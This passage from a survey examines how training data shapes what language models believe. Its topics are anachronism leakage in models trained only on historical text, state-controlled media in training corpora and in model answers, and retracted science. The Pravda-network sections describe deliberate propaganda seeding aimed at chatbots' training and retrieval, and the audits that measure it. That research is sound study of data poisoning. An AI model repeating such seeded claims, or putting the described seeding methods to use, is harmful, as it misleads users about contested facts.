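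However, these are mostly single answers, and a belief in the sense used here has to be stable. One user got an answer from talkie that a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", and another got an answer that a world war would break out in 1936. Some of its odd answers are also made up. When Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, asked for an SVG (a kind of computer graphic) of a pelican on a bicycle, the answer was that somebody had generated one in 1860. Nobody seems to have given talkie the tests of belief depth that researchers use on implanted claims.

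Polay and colleagues, who work on history and archives, object to treating talkie's answers as the views of 1930. The corpus contains only printed English, probably written mostly by white, male and well-off authors, and the developers haven't released it for others to check. Many people in 1930 rejected the views on race and women in talkie's answers, but they had less access to publishing. The selection problem arises here too, because publishers and libraries chose which texts to print and keep.

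### A cutoff doesn't give a model a date

The historian Benjamin Breen, who helped test talkie, asked 100 copies of it what year it was. He reports in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* that the median answer was around 1860. Some copies named Herbert Hoover, who was president in 1930, as the current president, and another named James Buchanan, who left office in 1861.

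The earlier formula for a mixture of sources helps explain this if we replace sources with years. A cutoff gives every later year zero weight, but it doesn't separate earlier years such as 1860 and 1930, so the model still learns a blend of answers that were right at different times.

Breen suggests that the early date also comes from the books the developers used to teach talkie to hold a conversation. These were etiquette manuals and similar works, one of them from 1859. Breen thinks the base model captures the 1920s well, and that this later training made the chatbot more Victorian.

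### A model that stops in 1913

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) explain more fully how to build and test a cutoff. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, making about 2.6 passes through the corpus. Books from Harvard's library make up almost 98 percent of the corpus, and most of the text dates from the nineteenth century.

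Library scans add new text to old books, so Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, notes about donors, web addresses and leftover web code. They also removed the lines on title pages that give a book's price or its publisher's address. Such lines often include the year of publication, so removing them may have deleted some of the few dates the model could have learned from.

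They were equally strict in turning the model into an assistant. Ordinary example conversations come from living people or current chatbots, so they would bring in modern language and opinions. Luo and colleagues built each example answer from a passage p in a document from before 1913, and a program accepted it only if

every word in the answer ∈ V(p) ∪ A

Here V(p) is the set of words in the passage, and A is a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "thou". Any number in the answer also had to appear in the passage. Claude Opus wrote questions to fit the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them for modern knowledge. The researchers then trained TypewriterLM itself to write questions, which gave them 287,860 question-and-answer pairs after filtering.

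To test the cutoff, they collected 2,344 dated events from Wikipedia's timelines, running from 1700 to 2025. They measured how surprising the model found each description, including the year, in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −ln P(description) / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

Dividing by ln 2 converts the result into bits, and each extra bit means the model gave the text half the probability. Dividing by the length in bytes (a byte is about one letter of English) lets researchers compare long descriptions with short ones.

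TypewriterLM's base model averaged 1.235 bits per byte on descriptions of events up to its cutoff and 1.604 on descriptions of later events. Over 100 letters, the difference comes to about 37 bits, so the model would give a typical description of a later event a probability more than 100 billion times lower than a typical description of an earlier event of the same length.

To check whether later events are harder to predict in general, Luo and colleagues ran the same test on Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on modern text. Its surprise stayed roughly flat over the decades and fell slightly for recent ones. Its ratio is 1.42, but that figure is based on only 38 events after its 2023 cutoff. Later descriptions are therefore not harder for every model, but the test doesn't show how much of TypewriterLM's surprise came from the events and how much from modern words in the descriptions.

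### Later text that slips in

A ratio also can't show that the training data contains no text from after the cutoff. On the same events, talkie's base model had a ratio of 1.41, higher than TypewriterLM's, yet talkie clearly learned from some text written after 1930, a problem researchers call temporal leakage.

In one example from Levine and colleagues, talkie correctly named Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. In the caption, they attribute the answer to the 13-billion-parameter model, but in the main text they attribute this knowledge to an earlier version with 7 billion. They say the larger model also has knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany. They had trained a classifier to find documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some of these documents.

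Modern text can get into the training data in several ways. A catalogue may give the wrong year, or a later edition may add a preface and footnotes. Levine and colleagues found that newer AI programs for transcribing scanned pages sometimes insert modern facts that aren't on the page.

TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version had learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced these leaks to two likely sources: a yearly report on mineral resources that began in 1882 and the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. The library can date volumes in such a series by the year the series began, so volumes from decades later passed the filter.

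Luo and colleagues also asked the models to explain events and give the year. The version of TypewriterLM trained on the larger question set did this for 0.1 percent of the events after its cutoff, but for only 6.2 percent of the events before it. Because the model recalled so few of the earlier events, the test may miss much of what leaked in from later text. Questions about events also wouldn't detect leaked attitudes, which the researchers acknowledge would be hard to find.

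### Books without dates

In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) tried to build a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840. English library books come with a year, but the files in the open collections Liu used give a title and at best a dynasty. The first attempt dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty, because the program mistook his surname for the dynasty.

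The resulting corpus contained little text from after 1644, but it included scattered material from the twentieth century. Liu found the problem by giving the model a list of emperors' reign names ending with the one in use in 1840. The model's top prediction for the next character was the first character in the name of the following reign, which began in 1851.

Liu then had a language model sort the books by title, category and opening characters, and deleted paragraphs that mentioned later reigns, modern publishers or modern scholars. The new corpus has 12,262 books and 1.28 billion characters. After retraining, the character that had been the model's first choice fell to 203rd. But Liu also searched for signs of later text that the cleaning rules hadn't used, and found several kinds, including 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in one medical classic.

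Liu tested the new 983-million-parameter model on a history of the Qing dynasty compiled between 1914 and 1927. The history covers years on both sides of the model's cutoff, so the style changes less than it would between separate books. Liu divided the model's surprise by that of Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model. This ratio was 0.958 for events up to 1820 and 1.326 for events after 1840, or 1.38 times as high. The same comparison between periods gave about 1.00 for four modern models.

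The best evidence comes from smaller models that Liu trained on different corpora. One used the 1840 corpus, and another used the same corpus plus 2.7 percent more text from later court records and books. The added text lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16. The two models had almost the same surprisal for events in every decade up to the 1810s, but their surprisal diverged in the 1820s, when the added records begin. So a small amount of text changed the probabilities the model assigned to events, but only for the period that text described.

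This also shows that the model's knowledge ends closer to 1820 than to 1840. Court historians waited until 1856 to compile the records of the reign that began in 1821, so a corpus that stops in 1840 contains little about the 1820s and 1830s. Modern corpora probably have a milder version of this gap, since people keep writing about an event for years after it happens.

### What post-training brings back

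A model pretrained only on old text can still pick up modern influences if a modern chatbot helps train it afterward. Levine and colleagues began talkie's post-training with old reference books, then rewarded it for answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged better. Its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. Finally, they trained it on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

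They acknowledge that this inevitably made talkie's behaviour more modern. Afterwards, the smaller version wrote lists in the style of web articles.

It is harder to tell whether fine-tuning also added new facts. In Luo and colleagues' test, the talkie chatbot could explain and date 34.5 percent of events before its cutoff, compared with 2.9 percent for the base model. Much of this gain may come from learning to answer questions, as with the invented biographies, where fine-tuning let a model use facts it had already stored. But some of the answers could have come from Claude, and the test can't distinguish those from facts the base model already had.

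### Age is not the only difference

talkie and its twin differ in more than the age of their text. The twin's corpus consists of web pages, many of them informal, while talkie's contains patents and court decisions. The web text was digital from the start, whereas every page of talkie's corpus had to go through a scanner.

Scanning errors greatly reduce how efficiently models learn from old texts. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on text from ordinary scanning software learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on the same texts typed out by people. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70 percent. Some of talkie's ignorance may therefore come from scanning errors rather than the limits of knowledge in 1930.

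Corpus size is another limit, because nobody can write new text from before 1913. TypewriterLM's corpus is less than a hundredth the size of Olmo 3's.

Writing style also affects test results. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday questions from a common-sense test in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 percent, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66 to 54 percent. Among Liu's smallest models, one had trained on no books labelled as Qing and another had trained on Qing books up to 1840. Neither had trained on later records, but post-1840 events were 17 percent more surprising to the first model, apparently because it had trained on less Qing official prose.

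A vintage model's wrong answer could come from its period's beliefs, the kinds of books libraries kept, bad scans or too little data. Liu's matched corpora come closest to separating these causes, because they hold most of them constant.

### Models trained on old and new text together

Modern corpora also contain old books, along with later text that contradicts them. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on modern corpora with models trained only on text from before a given year, using 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Each question came with a setting, such as an American encyclopedia published in 1897, and the right answers came almost entirely from texts of the time.

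In one version of the test, they checked whether a model gave the genuine answer a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones.

| Kind of question | talkie (base model) | Twin trained on the web |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in missing text | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Write a passage to fit a setting | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 44.0% | 34.1% |

Part of talkie's lead comes from style, since a model trained on modern prose may assign a higher probability to modern wording even when the content is wrong.

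When models wrote their own answers, the order reversed. The talkie chatbot got 22.6 percent on knowledge and reasoning, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 93.1 percent. GPT-5.4 is far more capable, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the training text's age. Underwood and colleagues also attached the wrong settings to the questions, which is a better test of whether GPT-5.4 used the date. Its scores fell by 6 to 14 points across the three kinds of question.

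Strong modern models can therefore answer as people in a past period would have when the prompt names the period, even though they were also trained on later text. But they still exaggerate the period's style and attitudes. Underwood and colleagues found that models used "thees and thous" where no one would have used them, and wrote female characters who were too pious.

Models may rely partly on specific parts of their network to recall which fact was true in a given year. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, found that a few attention heads, the components that pass information between words, help with this. Disabling these heads made the models worse at such questions but left their other knowledge intact.

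Most questions don't name a year, and then the model has to rely on its own idea of the present. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured this in two ways. They asked models for the year directly, and they also had models continue phrases such as "In 1960 there". A model that continues with "was" treats 1960 as past. They took the current year to be the first one for which

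P(was or were) < P(is, are or will)

For 13 base models, this year was within 0.85 years of the end of the training data on average. It depended on the pretraining text and shifted to a later year when training switched to a newer mix. The year a model stated outright was unreliable until the model was fine-tuned on example conversations, after which it stated the most common year in those conversations.

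The year a model stated could also differ from the year its verbs implied. Telling a model in its instructions that it was some other year changed the stated year 94.6 percent of the time, but the implied year only 1.7 percent of the time. This result supports Breen's explanation of why talkie gives the year as 1860. The verb test would be easy to run on talkie's base model, and might well give a later year.

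### Attaching dates to documents

*MAPLE*'s labels included web addresses and places, and other researchers have tried adding dates. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) describes a simple method from 2022 that shows a model each document's timestamp while training it to fill in hidden words. The model can then learn how likely a claim is given a particular date, P(claim | date), instead of an average over all dates.

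A more drastic method is to separate the training text by period. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, also lists families of English models in which each model has a different cutoff year. One family has twelve models, with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. Economists use such families to test forecasts, because a model that has already trained on the outcome can appear to have predicted it. *TiMoE* (2025) combines the periods in one system. It trains a separate expert, or submodel, on each period and switches off the experts for periods after the question's date. This keeps later facts out of an answer about the past, but it can't correct an error that everyone made at the time.

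Date labels could help with such errors if the corpus also contained later text that corrects them. The model could then learn that a claim was common in 1900 and rare by 2000, though it would still need a reason to prefer the later view.

Developers would also have to decide which date to attach to each text. Liu used the date of composition, so a later printing of an old book still counted as old, but a new preface to it did not. Luo and colleagues found that the library's date for a journal could be a century too early for a particular volume. For web pages, the crawl date would label an 1890 medical handbook as new if somebody posted it last week.

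## Audits of state-controlled news in training data and model answers

Publishers and libraries decided which old texts talkie could learn from. Governments that control the press have a similar influence over today's web, because they can have many newspapers print the same article and can stop critics from publishing. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated whether this influence affects chatbots' answers. The paper combines six studies, five of them on China.

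### Official text in an open corpus

The researchers began with two collections of Chinese articles that the state had written or selected. One contained 530,694 newspaper articles that they had traced to government scripts, and the other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine. They then searched for the same wording in the about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl.

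To compare two documents, they listed every run of five words in each. If no run occurs twice in the same document, their measure comes to

similarity = shared runs / √(runs in document 1 × runs in document 2)

A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match, so two documents with 500 runs each would need 100 in common. Two assistants checked pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3 and judged that in at least 86 percent of them, one document had copied the other or both had copied a shared source.

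About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent. That is 12 times as many as the same method matched with Chinese Wikipedia. The share of text on the relevant subject probably matters more to a model's answers than the overall share. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, between 3 and 24 percent matched. For football and the weather, the rate was close to the overall figure.

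Only 12.2 percent of the matched documents came from a known government or news site, though the true share could be higher because the list of news sites may be incomplete. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Some sites have to carry government scripts, but Waight and colleagues think official wording more often spreads when other sites pick it up.

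This is a real version of the eight copies of one agency report, but these copies are harder to recognise. Most matched pages contained only sections of official text, often mixed with unrelated material, and they remained in CulturaX after its duplicates were removed. Adding a web address to the start of each document wouldn't reveal the source either, because the address might belong to the machine manufacturer.

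The counts measure how far official wording has spread. A matching document isn't necessarily false, since a scripted article may accurately report that a meeting took place.

### What commercial models had memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so an open corpus can't show what they used. Waight and colleagues' second study therefore tested whether commercial models had memorised official text. The researchers selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it continued with a near copy of the rest.

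Excluding refusals, five GPT and Claude models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the official phrases. These rates were at least as high as those for ordinary web phrases. A model that can finish a distinctive phrase has probably trained on it, but the phrase could have come from any page that repeated it.

### Training a model on scripted news

The third study is the only one of the six in which the researchers changed a model's training text, so it provides the main causal evidence. They used Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on up to 64,000 documents of one of three kinds:

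- news articles that the government had scripted
- other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years
- Chinese web pages that matched neither collection of state articles

The researchers then fine-tuned all the copies on the same English instructions. They asked them 144 questions about Chinese politics, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China's government than the answer from a copy trained without the extra Chinese text. If the extra text had no effect, about half of the answers should be judged more favourable.

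After training on only 6,400 scripted news articles, almost 80 percent of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable than the original model's. Training on other state news or on web pages also raised the figure, but by less. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered that it is. The model trained on scripted news called China a democracy. The one trained on other state news denied that China was an autocracy and described its system as a hybrid.

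The comparison with other state news shows that neither the language nor the topic fully explains the effect. Scripted articles repeat the same claims in similar words, so any false claims would be coherent errors, which are harder for a model to filter out than random ones. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those that share many characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese.

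One of the paper's reviewers objected that commercial models train on official text mixed with neutral and critical text, whereas this fairly small model trained on almost nothing but official text at the end. The objection is reasonable, and much the same one applies to synthetic document fine-tuning. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but they acknowledge that text used late in training probably has more influence. They present the result as a plausible mechanism and don't claim to have reproduced commercial training.

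### Asking the same question in two languages

If official Chinese text influences commercial models, the influence should be strongest when people ask questions in Chinese. In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which language each question had been asked in. On 70 questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. On 191 questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance.

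They then used language models as judges, which let them test more models.

| Model | How often the answer to the Chinese question was more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for questions about the United States and Britain. The fifth study found similar results when it repeated the test with questions that real people had asked. These included 822 messages to ChatGPT and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

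These two audits vary the language of the question. They show that asking in Chinese makes the answers more favourable to China, but they can't show that official text is the reason. The gap could also come from Chinese speakers writing more favourably about their own country, or from censorship, which removes criticism without adding official articles.

The gap also remained after post-training, whereas Graf and colleagues had found that post-training removed most of a planted preference between companies from their larger models. The two results may not conflict, because Graf and colleagues used much smaller models, and both their planted text and their post-training were in English.

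### Press freedom in 37 countries

For the sixth study, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries where at least 70 percent of the national language's speakers live, among them Poland, Vietnam and Turkmenistan. They asked four GPT and Claude models 4,941 questions about these countries, their leaders and their institutions, in both the local language and English. Then they compared the answers with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

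The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in the local language was more favourable than the English one. In the countries with the freest press, results were similar in the two languages, or the English answer was more favourable. The pattern mostly held when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese. It didn't appear when they asked about the United States and China in the same local languages, so the cause isn't just that models are more positive in some languages.

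This evidence is correlational, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. People there may avoid criticising the government online out of fear, which would also be an effect of state control, but not of state media. Waight and colleagues say that none of the six studies is decisive, but argue that state control of the media best explains all of them together. The first three studies give good evidence that official text gets into training data and can change a model's answers. We still don't know how much of the difference between languages this text accounts for.

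Researchers can make a closer comparison when a model's training data is public. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified samples from the corpora of Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. Across eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the majority position in the documents correlated at 0.88 with the models' positions. Most of the base models already showed this correlation, so post-training can't be its only source. But the majority positions were very similar across the corpora, which makes it hard to tell what effect a different corpus would have had.

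### Newer models

Waight and colleagues ran the language audits in 2023 and 2024 and the memorisation and cross-national tests in early 2025, and companies have since replaced many of the models they tested. Messing, a co-author, repeated the main tests on current models in 2026. Across 38 countries, lower press freedom went with more favourable answers (a correlation of −0.89). Every current model still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the newer models tended to be even more positive in Chinese than the older ones.

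The newer models also completed far more of the official phrases. Larger models memorise more of everything, so this doesn't necessarily mean that they trained on more official text. They still completed official phrases at least as often as ordinary web text.

Among nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the answers most favourable to China in both languages. DeepSeek is a Chinese company subject to Chinese regulation, so its post-training decisions could explain this. The results for American models are better evidence about the effect of training text, since the Chinese government doesn't regulate their developers.

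### Favourable tone and false beliefs

Nearly all of these results concern tone. The judges chose whichever answer made a government look better, and an answer can do that by mentioning real achievements and leaving out real failures. The audits therefore show a slant in how models describe governments, but they don't measure how many false claims the models believe.

Waight and colleagues' supplement includes one test of facts, on public health advice rather than state media. They collected 1,128 official recommendations from 59 countries on the right age for a particular childhood vaccine dose. They asked three models, in each country's main language, what that age was. The most common answer matched the American schedule, whatever the language.

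For 487 of the recommendations, the country's schedule differed from the American one. GPT-4o gave the local age about 8 percent of the time when 60 percent of a language's speakers lived in the country, and about 17 percent of the time when 98 percent did. A model can therefore give a parent advice that is correct in the United States but wrong where the parent lives. The language of the question is a weak clue to the country, especially when several countries share the language.

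In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested how four open models responded to contested claims about the war in Ukraine, including denials of the atrocities at Bucha and Mariupol. The models shared a base model but were fine-tuned differently. When asked in Russian, the model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least, and the one adapted for Russian users rejected it most strongly. So a model's intended audience doesn't reliably predict which claims it will accept.

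### How much state media the web contains

China has so many websites that state media make up only a small part of what crawlers collect. For languages with less text online, the share can be much larger. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, matched web addresses in the FineWeb corpora against a database of state media outlets. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages, or 58 million after removing duplicates from repeated crawls.

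They count independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as "state media." The last column of the table gives the part from government-controlled outlets.

| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
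| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The rest of the Uyghur state media pages come from outlets without a label, so at least 10 percent of all Uyghur pages come from controlled outlets. The whole Uyghur collection has only about 166,000 pages, so a few outlets can supply much of a model's training text in the language. Waight and colleagues expect state influence to be strongest in languages like this, with little text online and most speakers in one country, but their audit didn't include Uyghur.

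The figure for Chinese is much lower than the 1.64 percent that Waight and colleagues found. The two studies used different corpora and different lists of state text, but the search method probably also contributes to the gap, because a search by web address finds only the outlets' own sites and misses copies elsewhere.

State media made up less than 1 percent of English-language pages throughout. Of those pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. This was partly because controlled outlets published much more from 2016 on. The last jump, which began in late 2024, happened because many independent publishers blocked web crawlers and most controlled outlets did not.

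Part of the rise also depends on the labels, because Li, Haider and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year. In 2025, the database's label for the US agency behind Voice of America changed from independent to controlled. With the 2022 labels, the rise is from 33 to 82 percent.

### Filtering out propaganda

Developers can try to remove such text before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis et al., 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde did this for a 30-billion-parameter model that covers 34 European languages. Tilde first blocked websites known for propaganda, using lists such as the one kept by Latvia's media regulator. It still found strongly anti-Western content and propaganda against Ukraine in the remaining Russian text.

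They then used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by the words that tended to occur together. They deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

The second step can catch copies that a list of websites misses, but it selects documents by topic, regardless of whether they are true. Along with the denials, it would probably remove a Russian journalist's report on war crimes and a careful history of the Second World War. The model also loses the Russian text that argues against the propaganda.

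Someone has to decide whether this loss is worthwhile and which topics and languages to treat this way. The decision is understandable for a company in Latvia, which borders Russia, but a government could use the same method to limit the information a model has about the government's critics.

### The Pravda network

State media mostly write for human readers, and their effect on models may be accidental. The Pravda network is the best-known case where researchers suspect a deliberate attempt to influence chatbots. Its about 150 websites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024.

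In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The group calls this "LLM grooming". Its own article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, describes the intent only as potential.

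The next month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers and debunked them in 48 percent, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*.

Accounts of the Pravda network often confuse what a model learned in training with what a chatbot finds by searching the web. The Alliance for Securing Democracy says the network's articles enter training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) makes the same claim in its headline, but quotes NewsGuard referring to chatbots' "retrieved data".

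A belief learned in training can affect any answer until the developer retrains the model, whereas a page found by search affects only the answers that use it.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute the charge in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. In April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, repeating each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, and collected 416 answers. Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned well-known false claims, and five closely followed obscure stories on Pravda sites.

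Only 21 answers, or 5 percent, supported a false claim. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers, almost all from Copilot. Fourteen of these were answers to NewsGuard's questions, and the other 20 were to questions based on obscure Pravda stories. Only four of the 34 used the site to support a false claim. Of the other 30, most warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to known disinformation, but about a third presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports".

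Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the main problem is data voids, meaning topics on which a search finds few reliable pages. They argue that if the network had influenced the models broadly, citations should also have appeared in answers about well-known claims. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its scoring rules, for using obscure questions designed to get around safeguards, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation.

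Their reply is convincing about how rarely ordinary users would see these claims, but less so about training. The chatbots could search the web, and a citation is a sign that they did. A model that had learned a false claim in training could repeat it without citing anything. The study also used only 13 questions, all in English, and Alyukov and colleagues call it preliminary.

Data voids don't rule out a deliberate campaign, because someone can fill a void on purpose. Lawfare describes how Storm-1516, a disinformation campaign, spread its stories through so many outlets that they turned up in search results. Data voids could also affect what a model learns in training. Researchers could test this by taking an open model whose training corpus they can check for Pravda pages, switching off web search, and asking about claims that appear only on those sites.

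Li, Haider and colleagues have already run a controlled experiment on search. They asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and varied the documents the models could retrieve. Retrieving Wikipedia articles usually brought the answers closer to Wikipedia's account. Retrieving state media moved the answers further from Wikipedia's account in 8 of 16 comparisons and closer in two. Answers differed most between languages when a model read only one country's English-language state media, which mostly addresses foreign readers. The models were older ones, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and newer models may weigh such sources better.

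Blocking the Pravda sites from search or training data would help only a little. Techdirt reports that, according to NewsGuard, the network keeps adding new web addresses and takes its articles from other sites, which would still be available.

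## Tests on retracted and overstated science

Scientific journals publicly retract articles they no longer consider reliable. But the retraction notice is a separate document, sometimes published years later, after reviews, news stories and other papers have repeated the claim. Hardly anyone corrects those copies. A training corpus can therefore contain a claim many times and its retraction once or not at all.

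In May 2025, a journal published an analysis of 51 studies that found large benefits from using ChatGPT for learning. The publisher retracted it nearly a year later, when it had more than 500 citations and almost half a million readers, according to Jacobs in *A major study claiming ChatGPT improves student learning has been retracted*. Many social media users had shared only the headline result.

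### Withdrawn claims in a corpus

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) counts the retracted papers in peS2o, the collection of academic papers in an open corpus called Dolma. Of 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, about 12,200 were in the collection. An estimated 79 percent of these, based on a sample of 145, had no mention of their retraction anywhere in peS2o. Dolma's web pages may contain some of the missing notices. Claude did almost all of the reading for this study, with little human checking.

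Papers keep citing retracted work. Gracia randomly sampled 397 retracted papers and found that 53 percent were cited at least a year after retraction. In *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, Mohasel Arjomandi (2026) found that 2.1 percent of 10.5 million biomedical papers cited work that had been retracted by January 2024. Some of the citing papers predate the retraction, but a model trained on them still gets the claim without the retraction notice.

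A retracted claim isn't necessarily false. Among the retraction notices that Gracia matched to peS2o, 27 percent gave errors or unreliable results as a reason, while 11 percent mentioned plagiarism and 10 percent duplicate publication. A plagiarised result can still be correct. Ideally, a model would learn from a retraction that the paper no longer counts as evidence, not that its claim is wrong.

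Failed replications are harder to trace, because the original paper usually stays in print without a notice. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, gives the example of ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. A large study across many laboratories found little support for it in 2016, but the earlier literature is full of positive results. Chauhan measures the problem as

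gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that hold up

and estimates 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56 for psychology. This is a rough figure. The 0.36 comes from one project that repeated 100 studies, the 0.92 is an assumption, and a failed replication doesn't prove that the original was wrong. Still, the selection works much like the drug company's press releases in the earlier example, since journals publish successes more readily than failures.

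### Asking models about retracted papers

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models on 161 articles that journals had retracted before October 2023. The articles had received an unusual amount of attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media, and the models' training data ran to mid-2024 or later, so the data had a good chance of including coverage of the retractions. The models couldn't search the web. Each prompt gave an article's title and abstract and asked whether the journal had retracted it.

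| Model | Recognised as retracted | Described as not retracted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 (18%) | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) | 88% |

The models rarely made the opposite mistake. Thelwall asked the same question about 34,070 articles that had not been retracted. The models wrongly called an article retracted in 28 of about 48,800 usable answers when they saw the title and abstract, and in 55 of about 49,000 when they saw the full text.

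Even so, warnings from these models would be unreliable. Suppose journals have retracted one paper in a thousand. Among a million papers, a model with the average error rates from the title-and-abstract test would flag about 150 of the 1,000 retracted papers and about 570 of the others, so nearly four in five of its warnings would be wrong.

The models had learned something about certain retractions, because they tended to recognise the same ones. All three recognised 14 of the articles, compared with about 0.5 expected if their answers were unrelated. All three missed 125.

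When a model recognised a retraction, it often got the details wrong. Gemma correctly identified a superconductivity paper as retracted but gave the reasons as data fabrication and poor reproducibility. The journal's notice said that the paper misdescribed the materials, measurements and data processing. For a mathematics article that nobody had retracted, one model made up a retraction notice that alleged plagiarism and named the wrong journal.

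An earlier study, *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a model takes retractions into account without a reminder. The researchers had GPT-4o mini rate the quality of 217 articles 30 times each. Journals had retracted most of the articles, and the rest had corrections or other serious concerns. None of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73 percent of the articles got an average score between "internationally excellent" and "world leading".

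The researchers then took 61 claims from the retracted articles and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of the answers described the claim as true, partly true or consistent with research, and 1.1 percent described it as false. The model affirmed every time that *Acinonyx kurteni* was the earliest known cheetah, although the only fossil was a forgery and the journal had retracted the paper in 2012. It was more cautious about Covid-19, consistently expressing doubt about claims on ivermectin, masks and vaccination. The test didn't include similar claims from sound papers for comparison, so we can't tell whether the retractions on other topics had lowered the model's confidence.

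Chatbots do somewhat better, but not reliably. *AI misuse of retracted literature* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) described the conclusions of 93 retracted stem cell papers to chatbots and asked which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o mentioned the retraction in about half of its answers, Grok 3 in about a third, and DeepSeek in none. DeepSeek invented a reference in 82 of its 93 answers, so it seldom named the retracted paper.

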